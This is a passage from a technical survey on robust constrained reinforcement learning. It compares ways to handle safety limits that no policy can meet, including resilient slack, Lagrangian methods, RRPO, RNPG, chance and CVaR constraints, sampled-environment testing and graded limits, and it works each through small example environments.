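*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) uses such a penalty. The designer sets limits without knowing whether any policy can meet them, and chooses a relaxation cost $h(s)$, which is zero without slack and typically gets steeper as the slack grows. The word "resilient" comes from ecology, where it describes ecosystems that adapt to a disruption by changing how they operate.

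Let $R(s)$ be the highest reward that a policy can earn with slack $s$. More slack never lowers $R$, and in a single environment each further unit adds at most as much as the one before. Ding and colleagues raise the limit until the marginal gain in reward, $R'(s)$, equals the marginal relaxation cost, $h'(s)$. This point, which they call a resilient equilibrium, maximises $R(s) - h(s)$. They prove that one always exists and that it is unique if $h$ is strictly convex.

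In the ten-round example, $R(s) = 3 + s$ for memoryless policies once $s$ reaches 2. If $h(s) = \alpha s^2$, the marginal gain is 1 and the marginal cost is $2\alpha s$, so the rule of setting them equal gives $s = 1/(2\alpha)$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the slack is 2.5, the limit becomes 5.5 and the agent goes left with probability 0.55. For any $\alpha$ above 0.25, the formula gives a slack below 2, which no memoryless policy can meet, so the slack stays at 2.

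In a realistic problem nobody knows $R(s)$ beforehand. The algorithm gets around this with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the weight on the safety cost during training. At the solution, $\lambda$ equals the extra reward that a little more slack would bring. Training starts with no slack and $\lambda = 0$, and each iteration makes three updates:

1. The policy shifts towards actions with a higher reward minus $\lambda$ times the safety cost.
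2. The slack grows if $\lambda$ is above $h'(s)$ and shrinks if it is below.
3. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises if the policy exceeds the loosened limit and falls if the policy stays under it.

Ding and colleagues prove that with this method, ResPG-PD, the average shortfall in $R(s) - h(s)$ and the average violation both shrink at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ iterations. Reaching an accuracy of $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations, as with comparable methods that have fixed limits. The proof requires only that some policy meets the limits with room to spare once they are loosened enough. However, violation here means the excess over the loosened limit. The theorem doesn't bound in advance how far the policy ends up above the original limit, which depends on $h$.

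An average over training is also a poor guide to the final policy, which may still be oscillating. A second method, ResOPG-PD, damps the oscillation by computing each step from a prediction of the next one. Its latest policy converges, although the proof needs further conditions, such as a strongly convex relaxation cost. The proofs for both methods use exact values of each policy, and Ding and colleagues leave learning from samples to future work.

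In a random constrained MDP with 20 states and 5 actions, ResOPG-PD converged with the slack penalty $\alpha$ set to $0.03$, $0.2$ and $1$, while ResPG-PD failed to converge at $0.03$. Higher penalties led to less slack.

The other two experiments used limits that no policy could meet. A robot had to spend a minimum amount of time in each of two areas and as much time as possible in a third. With three locations and $\alpha = 0.1$, both methods loosened one limit more than the other. On a larger map with $\alpha = 0.08$, ResOPG-PD without slack produced a policy that never monitored the third area, the only one that earned reward. With slack, the policy divided its time among all three areas and earned more.

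The discussion so far assumes a single environment. To apply the method to an uncertainty set, a designer has to replace every expected total with its worst case and recompute it at each iteration, which is practical for a short list of environments or a rectangular set. The harder problem is that the proofs rely on diminishing returns to slack. They always hold in one environment because a memoryless policy can match the average reward and safety cost of any coin toss between two policies. With several environments, there is sometimes no memoryless policy that does this, as in the two-decision example with A and B.

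### Lagrangian training when no policy is safe

Ordinary Lagrangian training keeps the limit fixed and adjusts only the policy and the multiplier $\lambda$. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, $\lambda$ tends to rise while the policy breaks the limit and to fall otherwise. If no policy meets the limit, $\lambda$ grows without bound. In the ten-round example, the worst-case excess is always at least 2, so with a learning rate of $\eta$, $\lambda$ rises by at least $2\eta$ at every update. The resilient version avoids this unbounded growth because the slack starts to grow as soon as $\lambda$ passes $h'(s)$.

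A huge multiplier $\lambda$ isn't necessarily bad for safety, because once it far outweighs the reward, the agent in effect minimises only the violation. This probably explains why the robot without slack ignored the rewarded area. But the gradients grow with $\lambda$, so a step size that worked at first eventually becomes too large. A designer can cap $\lambda$, which turns the method into a penalty with the cap as its weight.

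Training can also end on a very bad policy. Suppose the ten-round agent has one multiplier for E1 and another for E2, and always picks the best memoryless policy for their current values. The weighted total is linear in $p$, so the best policy is always a pure one, either "always left" or "always right". Always going left exceeds the limit by 7 in E2 and stays 3 under it in E1, so the multiplier for E2 rises by $7\eta$ and the one for E1 falls by $3\eta$ with each update. Eventually always going right becomes the better choice, and the roles reverse. Both multipliers climb by $2\eta$ per update on average. Over a long run, the agent averages about 5 violations in each environment, the best that memoryless policies can do. But the policy in place when training stops has 10 violations in one of the two environments.

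### The duality gap

Lagrangian methods can go wrong even when a robustly safe policy exists. They rely on strong duality, meaning that choosing the best multiplier first and the policy second gives the same value as solving the original problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where the two values differ.

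The example has two states, which we can think of as work and maintenance. Each step at work earns a reward of 1. A step in maintenance earns nothing but counts towards a required total, and after each one the agent returns to work. At work, the agent can either stay or try to enter maintenance, which succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. The discount factor is 0.5.

If the agent tries to enter maintenance with probability $x$ whenever it is at work, its reward falls to $16/(8+3x)$ in the worst case, which is when attempts succeed most often. Its maintenance total falls to $2x/(8+x)$ in the worst case, which is when attempts succeed least often.

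Suppose the discounted maintenance total must be at least 0.1. The best memoryless policy then has $x = 8/19$ and earns about 1.727, while the dual problem has a value of about 1.755. The gap is $3/110$, or about 0.027. (Ma and colleagues print a gap of $21/22$, but they calculate it for a required total of 1, and no policy in the example can guarantee more than $2/9$.)

An agent can earn the higher value by making a random choice before the first step. With probability 0.45 it tries to enter maintenance at every opportunity, and otherwise it never tries. No memoryless policy does as well here, because one environment is worst for reward and another is worst for maintenance. If there were only one environment, some memoryless policy would do equally well. The strong duality result of Zhang and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, is for a class of policies that allows this kind of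 random choice.

The resilient equilibrium can select the worst amount of slack, as the same example shows. If the required total is $m$, the best worst-case reward is $2 - 3m/(1+m)$. As slack lowers $m$ from $2/9$ to 0, the marginal gain in reward rises from about 2 to 3. Suppose that each unit of slack carries a penalty of 2.5. The equilibrium is where the marginal gain equals 2.5, at $m \approx 0.095$. The reward minus the total penalty is about 1.42 there, the lowest value in the range. Keeping $m$ at $2/9$ gives 1.45, and dropping the requirement gives 1.44.

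### Rectified Robust Policy Optimization

Because of the gap, Ma and colleagues designed a method without multipliers, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO). At each iteration, it computes the policy's worst-case reward and safety costs. If a safety cost exceeds its limit by more than a tolerance $\delta$, the next update reduces that cost. If every cost is within tolerance but the reward is more than $\delta$ below the best on record, the update increases the reward. Otherwise, the algorithm stores the policy and its reward as the new record. At the end, it returns the best policy it has stored.

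The tolerance $\delta$ is itself a slack. If every policy exceeds a limit by more than $\delta$, the algorithm never stores a policy, so it can't return one. In the ten-round example, $\delta$ would have to be at least 2 for the algorithm to return a policy.

The proof also requires a tolerance that more training can't remove. Ma and colleagues bound both the loss of reward and the violation by a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$ plus a term proportional to $c$, the diameter of the uncertainty set. The diameter is the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of any two environments, so it is small if the environments are nearly identical. For E1 and E2 it is 1, the maximum, because the same action is certainly safe in one and certainly harmful in the other, so the bound is of little use there. An earlier version of the paper left out the term in $c$, an error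 that Ma and colleagues corrected after a public discussion. They thank Arnob Ghosh and Toshinori Kitamura for their comments.

One experiment uses a 4-by-6 grid, where a short path to the target passes dangerous blocks and a longer path avoids them. The expected discounted number of times the agent hits a block or leaves the grid is limited to 0.2. Moves always succeed in the training environment, but in the test environment the agent sometimes slips. RRPO learned the longer path, while CRPO, the older method it builds on, learned the short one and risked breaking the limit. This comparison mainly shows the value of considering the worst case, since CRPO accounted for only the training environment.

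A test on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a limit on energy use, gives more evidence about doing without multipliers. RRPO earned more reward within the limit than a robust Lagrangian method. In the grid experiment, the longer path is safe even when the agent slips, so the results don't show how RRPO behaves when no policy is safe.

### Lowering the largest violation first

Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, propose a method called RNPG that does have a natural answer in that case. Write $J_0$ for a policy's worst-case objective cost, and $J_n$ for its worst-case safety costs. The method minimises

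$$\max\Big\{\, \frac{J_0(\pi)}{\lambda},\ \max_n \big(J_n(\pi) - b_n\big) \Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a large fixed number that scales down the objective. At each step the algorithm improves whichever term is larger. When a policy is well over a limit, the algorithm therefore reduces the largest violation first, and it turns to the objective once the violations are small or gone. EpiRC-PGS, the method whose guarantee its developers withdrew, minimises a similar maximum but has to repeat the minimisation for many budgets.

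When no policy is safe, every policy has a worst-case violation of at least $v > 0$. The objective cost is at most $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$, so if $\lambda \ge H/v$, the first term never exceeds the second. Minimising the formula then gives a least-violating policy. In the ten-round example, suppose each move right has an objective cost of 1, so the total is at most 10. Any $\lambda$ of 5 or more then gives $p = 1/2$. If several policies tie for the least violation, the formula does not distinguish between them by reward. To find the one with the highest reward, a designer can raise the limits by $v$ and optimise again.

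The theorems of Ganguly and colleagues don't cover this use, since both assume a safe policy exists. The stronger one assumes strict feasibility, meaning the optimal policy meets every limit with a known margin $\xi$ to spare. The algorithm tightens the limits by $\xi$ and takes on the order of $1/(\varepsilon^2\xi^2)$ iterations to return a safe policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. Without a known margin, it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ iterations, and the policy may exceed the limits by up to $\varepsilon$.

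In their experiments, Ganguly and colleagues didn't use $\xi$ and set $\lambda = 50$ throughout. They measured these run times, in seconds, on a desktop computer without a graphics processor:

| Task | RNPG | EpiRC-PGS, $\gamma = 0.9$ | EpiRC-PGS, $\gamma = 0.99$ | EpiRC-PGS, $\gamma = 0.995$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swimming | 48.6 | 190.5 | 228.7 | 290.2 |
| Random MDP (Garnet) | 78.4 | 290.2 | 316.2 | 453.1 |
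| Modified FrozenLake | 160.3 | 453.7 | 561.5 | 620.1 |
| Garbage collection | 177.1 | 344.9 | 400.1 | 489.5 |

RNPG was about two to four times as fast as EpiRC-PGS at $\gamma = 0.9$. The table lists only one RNPG time per task, without its discount factor, so the larger ratios at higher $\gamma$ are harder to interpret. In the river-swimming task, where the danger increases towards one bank, RNPG found a safe policy and EpiRC-PGS did not.

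Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that minimising the largest of several worst-case costs is NP-hard to approximate, even for rectangular sets. Unless P = NP, a polynomial bound can therefore hold only under assumptions that exclude the hard cases. The latest version of the RNPG paper makes two strong assumptions.

One assumption keeps every environment close to a nominal model, such as the simulator. For some $\beta < 1$, every transition probability $p$ must satisfy $\gamma p \le \beta p_0$, where $p_0$ is its nominal value. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a transition can be at most about 11% more likely in any environment than in the nominal model, and at $\gamma = 0.995$, about 0.5%. The hard cases violate this assumption because their first transition may lead to any of many states, and a nominal model can't give each of them a probability near 1.

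The other assumption, which the first version of the paper lacked, is that a single policy minimises the maximum from every starting state. This fails in the two-decision example because an agent that starts at B should toss a fair coin there, whereas the best memoryless policy from A makes a definite choice at B.

The guarantee therefore applies only to a narrow class of problems, and a policy that still exceeds the limit when training ends may not be the one that exceeds it least.

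### Slack for estimation error

Even when a safe policy exists, allowing a small violation of the limit can reduce the number of episodes needed for learning. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares learning with and without this slack in one environment with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. If the learned policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$, about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is no more than are needed without a safety limit. If no violation is allowed, the bound is $SAH^5/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$, where $\zeta$ is the margin by which the limit can be met. With 10 steps and $\zeta = 0.1$, the second bound is 10,000 times the first.

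The same idea works for uncertainty sets. In *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025), a slack of $\varepsilon/2$ allows for estimation error and keeps the total violation within $\varepsilon$. For limits on the long-run average cost, *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) bounds the number of samples needed at order $1/\varepsilon^4$ under a slackness assumption and $1/\varepsilon^6$ without it. In both cases the policy may exceed the limit by $\varepsilon$. This slack shrinks as the agent collects more data, but memoryless policies in the ten-round example need a slack of 2 however much data the agent has.

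### Is a limit that bends still a safety limit?

A safety limit is meant to set how much harm is acceptable, regardless of what is achievable. It no longer does that if the designer raises it until some policy can meet it. With a common slack, adding an environment to the uncertainty set can also have the perverse effect of permitting more harm in all the others. In the ten-round example, adding E4, where both actions always cause a violation, raises the least common slack from 2 to 7, and the new limit of 10 applies in E1 and E2 as well. Separate slacks avoid this by allowing 10 violations in E4 and keeping the limit at 5 elsewhere.

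One argument for loosening the limit is that refusing to do so doesn't make anyone safer if the machine is going to run anyway. The machine will exceed the original limit in at least one environment, and it's better to know by how much. For a given policy and a short list of environments, the worst-case excess is easy to calculate, and the figure is valid even if another policy would exceed the limit by less. An operator can then weigh the excess against the benefits, set money aside for repairs or decide not to run the machine. This is a good argument when the harms are small and repairable, such as wear on a motor, wasted energy or late deliveries.

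A bound on expected violations is a much weaker safeguard when the number of violations in a single run matters. At $p = 1/2$ the ten-round agent averages 5 violations in either environment, but it has 8 or more in about 5% of runs. A machine that breaks at 8 violations would break in those runs, even though the agent meets a bound of 5 expected violations.

The reply fails altogether for deaths and other irreversible harms, because nobody can repair the excess harm, even when it is known. It also fails when the designer has no right to raise the limit, either because the law sets it or because the people who would suffer the extra harm haven't agreed to the change. In these cases the designer has to compare the policy that violates the limit least with leaving the machine switched off.

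## Requiring safety in most environments instead of all

A designer who can't accept a higher limit can keep the original one without requiring the policy to meet it in every environment. Most ways of doing this need a probability distribution $\nu$ over the uncertainty set that gives each environment's probability of being the true one. In the ten-round example, suppose E1 has probability 0.9 and E2 has probability 0.1. The policy "always left" is not robustly safe, but it is safe in E1, which is probably the true environment.

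### Average, chance and tail-risk constraints

The simplest option is to apply the limit to the average over environments:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\nu}\big[J_{c,P}(\pi)\big] \le b.$$

"Always left" averages $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 10 = 1$ violation, under the limit of 3. A memoryless policy that goes left with probability $p$ averages $9 - 8p$ violations, so it meets the limit whenever $p$ is at least 0.75.

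Limiting the average cost guarantees little about the environment the agent is actually in. If the limit is $b$, the probability that the true environment has a cost of $kb$ or more is at most $1/k$, since costs can't be negative. A limit of 3 therefore allows up to a 30% probability that the agent has 10 violations. To guarantee at most 3 violations in E2 through the average alone, the designer would have to lower the limit to 0.3, which no memoryless policy can meet. Averaging also doesn't help when success must be certain. Bordais and Raskin prove that a policy succeeds with probability 1 on average only if it does so in every environment with positive probability.

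A chance constraint instead requires the original limit to hold with a stated probability over environments:

$$\Pr_{P\sim\nu}\big[J_{c,P}(\pi) \le b\big] \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

*Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010) studies this kind of criterion for rewards, as a compromise between optimistic and pessimistic views of the unknown parameters. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, "always left" qualifies, as does every $p \ge 0.7$. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the policy must also be safe in E2, and again no memoryless policy qualifies.

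A 90% chance constraint requires that the true environment meet the limit with probability at least 0.9. It doesn't bound the harm in the remaining cases, so exceeding the limit by one violation counts the same as exceeding it by seven. If the agent earns a reward for each move left, the best policy under the constraint is "always left", which causes 10 violations in E2. A policy with $p = 0.7$ would also satisfy the constraint, with only 7 violations in E2.

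Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of the harm into account. It is the average cost over the worst share $\alpha$ of environments, weighted by their probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\pi) = \min_z \Big\{ z + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\nu}\big[\max(J_{c,P}(\pi) - z,\, 0)\big] \Big\} \le b.$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero it approaches the worst case. For "always left", a worst share of at least 0.1 contains all of E2, with any remainder from E1, so the average is $0.1 \times 10/\alpha = 1/\alpha$. That gives 2 violations over the worst half and 5 over the worst fifth. "Always left" therefore meets the limit of 3 only if $\alpha$ is at least one third. At exactly one third it is the only memoryless policy that meets the limit, and for any smaller $\alpha$ none does.

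A CVaR constraint requires a policy's average cost in the worst $\alpha$ share of environments to be at most $b$. A policy that meets this constraint also keeps its cost within $b$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. But because the constraint limits only an average, a policy that meets it at $\alpha = 1/3$ can still have 10 violations in E2.

All three constraints treat the environment as a random draw, but each machine operates in only one environment. If a company sells 1,000 machines and a tenth of its customers live in E2, about 100 machines will have 10 violations each. The average is one violation per machine, but the customers in E2 suffer all the harm. With a single machine, the probability of 0.9 reflects only the designer's confidence, and the machine will have either no violations or 10.

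The average is also the same whether or not the environment is fixed. If E1 or E2 were drawn independently each round, "always left" would still average one violation, but only about 1.3% of runs would have more than 3 violations. In a fixed environment, it has a 10% chance of 10 violations.

### Why "most" is harder to compute than "all"

Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, treat these criteria as cases of one problem. The transition probabilities are random, so a policy's expected total reward is random too. A risk measure, such as the mean, a percentile, CVaR or the worst case, turns the distribution of that expected total into a single number. The paper studies rewards, but with a single safety cost the same calculation determines whether any policy meets the limit.

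A theorem identifies which risk measures are compatible with dynamic programming, the recursive method that computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. The theorem covers risk measures that depend only on the distribution of outcomes and never rank a better outcome below a worse one. When the environment is fixed, only the worst case and the best case are compatible. If the environment is redrawn independently at every step, the mean is also compatible. CVaR is incompatible in both cases because the CVaR of a sum of independent quantities generally isn't the sum of their CVaRs.

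A small example shows why the mean fails in a fixed environment. A machine earns 1 for each step it spends in a starting state, and remains there with an unknown probability $X$, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. With a discount factor of 1/2, its expected total is $2\ln 2$, or about 1.386. Adding the first reward to the discounted average value of the next state gives only about 1.347. This figure is too low because the calculation treats $X$ as if it were new at each step. But $X$ is fixed, so a machine that has stayed once is more likely to have a high $X$ and to stay again.

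Benyamine and colleagues also compare how hard it is to compute the best policy, with the discount factor held fixed:

| Criterion | Environment fixed | Environment redrawn at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case, convex rectangular set | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Mean | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Percentile | NP-hard | NP-hard |

The difficulty of the problem for conditional value at risk (CVaR) is reportedly unknown. A designer who requires safety in most environments instead of all may therefore make a safe policy possible but lose the efficient method for finding one. Benyamine and colleagues suggest keeping extra information in the state or improving the policy by gradient descent, though the best policy may then need memory.

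Another option is to solve the percentile problem approximately. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a method by Delage and Mannor with error of order $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon N^*}$, where $N^*$ is the number of observed transitions for the least-observed state-action pair. For the same bound, a 99% guarantee ($\varepsilon = 0.01$) takes ten times as much data as a 90% one ($\varepsilon = 0.1$). The bound is useless if some action has never been tried in some state, which is likely for actions that look dangerous.

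### Testing on sampled environments

A designer doesn't need a formula for $\nu$ to check a chance constraint. It is enough to be able to draw environments from it, for instance by flying a drone on randomly chosen days. Suppose a policy is unsafe in a share $\varepsilon$ or more of environments. The probability that it passes in all of $N$ independent draws is then at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If all $N$ draws are clean and

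$$(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta,$$

the designer can conclude with confidence $1-\beta$ that the failing share is below $\varepsilon$. For a failing share of 1% and 95% confidence, 299 clean draws are enough, because $0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495$. Lowering the share to 0.1% takes 2,995 draws.

The number of samples required doesn't depend on how complicated the environments are. Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) prove this for a related sampling method in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*. The sample size for their method doesn't depend on the number of states or random parameters. In their experiments, several thousand samples gave tight bounds.

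A policy can pass the test and still cause severe harm in a rare environment. If E2 had a probability of 0.1%, 299 draws would not include it about 74% of the time, and "always left" would pass. The conclusion that fewer than 1% of environments fail would be correct, but an agent in E2 would still have 10 violations.

The 95% means that a policy that fails in 1% or more of environments has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that a particular policy is safe. If the designer tries ten policies on the same draws and keeps one that passes, the chance that at least one policy that fails this often passes the test can be up to ten times as high. Keeping that chance to at most 5% takes 528 draws.

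The calculation assumes that the draws come from the distribution the machine will face in use. If a simulator never produces icy roads, testing on more of its roads won't show whether the policy is safe on ice.

It also assumes that the test environments were not used in training, since a policy can do well on the environments it trained on and badly elsewhere. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives guarantees without a separate test set. It counts the support samples, which are roughly those that the resulting policy depends on. If the policy depends on only a few of several hundred samples, the others serve almost as a fresh test, so the guarantee is stronger.

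Finally, the simple formula requires knowing for certain whether the policy is safe in each test environment, and a few trial runs can't distinguish an expected count of 2.9 violations from one of 3.1. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) removes this requirement. For each test environment, the method estimates the transition probabilities from recorded runs, puts a confidence interval around each, and computes the policy's worst performance within those intervals. The result is a lower bound on performance that has only a small probability of being wrong. The paper's theorem allows for a few wrong bounds among the $N$ environments, so its guarantee covers both the uncertainty from testing a limited number of environments and the uncertainty from observing a limited number of runs in each.

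In one experiment by Schnitzer and colleagues, a drone had to reach a target without hitting obstacles, in weather that varied between environments. They used 300 environments for training and another 300 for testing, with up to a million runs in each. They showed with 99% confidence that the drone's chance of success falls below 0.71 in at most 2.7% of environments. If they had known exactly whether the drone met that threshold in each environment, the bound would have been about 1.5%. The share they measured was about 0.3%, so the bound was cautious.

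A designer can also discard the worst test environments. This may raise the guaranteed chance of success, but the guarantee then covers fewer environments. When Schnitzer and colleagues discarded the ten worst of the 300 test environments, the bound on the share of environments where the guarantee fails rose to 7.5%, and the measured share rose to 5.7%.

### Shrinking the radius of the set

Many uncertainty sets contain every environment within some radius of a nominal model. If no policy is safe in the whole set, the designer can choose a smaller radius.

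In the ten-round example, E1 can be the nominal model. The possible environments then include blends of E1 and E2, where going left causes a violation with probability $q$ and going right causes one with probability $1-q$. E1 has $q = 0$ and E2 has $q = 1$, so $q$ is used as the distance from E1. "Always left" has $10q$ expected violations, so it meets the limit of 3 up to a radius of 0.3. No memoryless policy is safe over a larger radius.

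One can choose the policy with the largest safe radius instead of fixing a radius in advance. *Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses this rule for problems with repeated one-off choices. It defines an action's critical radius as the largest disturbance under which the action still reaches a target, and picks the action with the largest critical radius. In the ten-round example, the rule selects "always left".

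A designer who shrinks the set's radius may mistakenly keep the old confidence level. If the original set contained the true environment with 95% probability, the smaller one may contain it with only 60% probability, and the safety guarantee then holds with only 60% probability. If new data have ruled out the outer environments, however, the smaller set can keep the 95% level. Removing an environment because no policy is safe in it is a separate decision, because it doesn't depend on the environment's distance from the nominal model.

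Kurtz and van Parys (2026) argue in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* that choosing the radius is especially hard when the nominal model comes from modern machine learning. Such models are often accurate, but the best provable bound on their error may be far larger than their typical error. A radius based on the provable bound gives a useless guarantee, while one based on the typical error has no proof to support it.

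### Letting the limit loosen with distance

With a smaller radius, the limit applies in full to environments inside the radius and not at all to those outside it. Ben-Tal, Boyd and Nemirovski (2006), in *Extending Scope of Robust Optimization*, propose a gradual alternative. They point out that covering every physically possible case can make a robust problem infeasible, but that ignoring extreme cases is unwise. For example, a communication network should have short delays in normal traffic and longer but controlled delays after an exceptional event.

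Applied to a safety cost, their idea is to choose a normal range $\mathcal{U}_0$, where the limit holds in full, and a sensitivity $k$. For every possible environment, inside or outside the range, the policy must satisfy

$$J_{c,P}(\pi) \le b + k \cdot \mathrm{dist}(P,\, \mathcal{U}_0).$$

The permitted violation grows in proportion to the distance from the normal range, and that distance is zero inside the range. Ben-Tal, Brekelmans and colleagues call this the globalised robust counterpart and extend it to a wider class of constraints and distance measures in *Globalized robust optimization for nonlinear uncertain inequalities* (2017).

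If the normal range contains only E1, the smallest possible $k$ for memoryless policies is 4, which $p = 0.7$ achieves. If the range extends to $q = 0.1$, the smallest $k$ is 5, at $p = 0.75$. These are the expected violations at different distances from E1:

| Policy | $q = 0$ (E1) | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.3$ | $q = 1$ (E2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Always left", the largest safe radius | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
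| $p = 0.75$, normal range up to 0.1 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 7.5 |
| $p = 0.7$, normal range only E1 | 3 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 7 |

"Always left" is better near the nominal model and worse far from it. "Always left" is probably the best of the three policies if E2 is a remote possibility and the damage is repairable. The graded policies make more sense if 10 violations would destroy the machine but 7 would not.

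In robust satisficing, a closely related approach, the decision-maker chooses a target instead of a radius. *Robust Satisficing* (Long, Sim and Zhou, 2022) motivates the approach with the shortage of data. A company that plans weekly from a year's records has at most 52 samples, which may be too few to describe the uncertainty accurately.

Ruan, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Satisficing MDPs*, adapt the idea to sequential decisions. They require a target reward $\tau$ in the nominal model, consider all possible transition probabilities, and minimise the rate at which constraint violations grow with distance. The constraints in their formula are the balance equations that link how often the agent visits each state, not safety limits. A designer could put a safety limit in their place:

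$$\min_{\pi,\,k\ge 0}\ k \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c,P}(\pi) \le b + k \cdot \mathrm{dist}(P, \hat P)\ \text{ for all } P, \qquad R_{\hat P}(\pi) \ge \tau,$$

where $\hat P$ is the nominal model and $R_{\hat P}(\pi)$ is the expected reward there. If each move left earns 1, a target of 7 gives $p = 0.7$ and $k = 4$, while a target of 8 gives $p = 0.8$ and $k = 5$. A more ambitious target thus makes the policy more sensitive to errors in the model. Ruan and colleagues argue that a target is easier to choose than a radius because it is in the same units as the reward. In their experiments, the policies reached targets well above the best worst-case reward that a robust MDP could guarantee.

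Kurtz and van Parys show that, under typical convexity assumptions, satisficing is only a form of robust optimisation, since the same decision also minimises the worst-case cost for some radius. This holds in the ten-round example, where every $p$ from 1/2 to 1 has the same worst case of 5 violations at a radius of exactly 1/2, so $p = 0.7$ is among the best policies for that radius. Choosing a target is then an indirect way of choosing a radius, although the graded bound on violations still gives the designer information that a single worst-case figure doesn't.

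Their own method measures the gap, at each radius, between a policy's worst case and the best worst case achievable if the right radius were known, and it controls the gaps at all radii together. In the ten-round example, minimising the largest gap gives $p = 0.75$. At every radius, this policy's worst case is at most 2.5 violations above the best achievable. Like the other graded methods, this one doesn't bring E2 under the limit.

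### Are the probabilities justified?

People often use an uncertainty set because they don't know how likely each environment is, so assigning probabilities to that set to make an infeasible problem feasible seems odd. "Always left" became acceptable because E1 was given a probability of 0.9, and a designer under pressure to find a solution could have made that number up.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, defend robust satisficing when probabilities are unknown. They argue that trying to maximise expected value may be self-deceptive in such cases, and that a decision-maker should ask what outcome is good enough and choose the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances.

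Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, ask whether this advice is plausible only because it implicitly appeals to probabilities after all. The worry is serious because "widest" depends on how one measures the circumstances. Suppose a braking policy is safe if the road's friction coefficient is at least 0.4, and the possible values run from 0.2 to 1. The policy is then safe over 75% of the range. Stopping distance is inversely proportional to friction, so the same roads have stopping distances from 1 to 5 units, and the policy is safe from 1 to 2.5, which is only 37.5% of that range. Preferring one scale without a reason is much like choosing a probability distribution without a reason. The same problem affects every method that uses a radius or a distance.

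Designers already use probability judgements to choose an uncertainty set, which is an argument for also using them in a chance constraint. They usually leave out environments they consider too unlikely to matter, and sets estimated from data often come with an explicit confidence level. But a chance constraint requires knowing how likely each environment inside the set is, and a 95% confidence level for the whole set doesn't determine that.

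*Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Xu and Mannor, 2010) takes a middle position. It describes the uncertainty with nested sets, each with its own confidence level, and requires the policy to do well under the worst distribution compatible with them. In the ten-round example, "always left" meets the average constraint as long as E2 has a probability of at most 0.3, so the designer needs evidence only for that upper bound, not for E2's exact probability. If there is no evidence even for a bound, the policy has to meet the average constraint under every distribution, including one that makes E2 certain, which is the original requirement of safety in every environment.

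The case for using probabilities is strongest when they are measured frequencies, such as how often a fleet of delivery robots carries loads of different weights or how often an airport has each kind of weather. It is weakest when the environments represent rival theories about how a new machine will behave, since no one can draw 299 independent samples from those. A designer can still use a graded limit with such theories, but has to defend the choice of distance and decide whether the harm the limit permits in the remote environments is acceptable.

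## Leaving out environments that cannot be made safe

Unlike leaving out unlikely environments, leaving out environments where no policy is safe doesn't require knowing their probabilities. It also gives up no guarantee that any policy could have met. But in a large set, nobody knows beforehand which environments have no safe policy, and keeping them can ruin training for all the others.

### How one hopeless environment spoils training

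Worst-case training improves the policy in whichever environment it currently does worst. If the ten-round example includes E4, where both actions always cause a violation, every policy has a worst case of 10 violations. A policy with memory that averages 0.5 violations in E1 and E2 then scores no better than one that always goes left, so training does not favor it. If the harm in E4 depended on the policy, training could reduce it, but would target only E4 until another environment became the worst.

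*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a self-driving car. During training, an adversary picks the conditions in which the current policy does worst. It can pick an extreme snowstorm and a starting speed at which the car is certain to lose its grip. Every policy fails there, so doing nothing is as good as any other action, and a car that trains only on such cases never learns to drive in good weather.

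Their second example is adaptive cruise control, where the car must not hit the one in front. The conditions vary in how hard the car can brake and how fast it is initially closing the gap. Suppose the gap is 50 metres and the car in front keeps a steady speed. A car that closes at speed $v$ and can brake at rate $a$ needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop closing. At 20 metres per second, it needs 25 metres on a dry road with $a = 8$, but 200 metres on ice with $a = 1$, so on ice the car crashes under every policy. At 9 metres per second on the ice, it needs 40.5 metres, so it can avoid a crash if it brakes fully within about a second.

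Domain randomisation, the common technique of drawing training conditions at random, avoids the tie between policies. But it gives little practice in conditions that are rare and difficult yet survivable, such as the slow approach on ice.

### Searching for the largest safe subset

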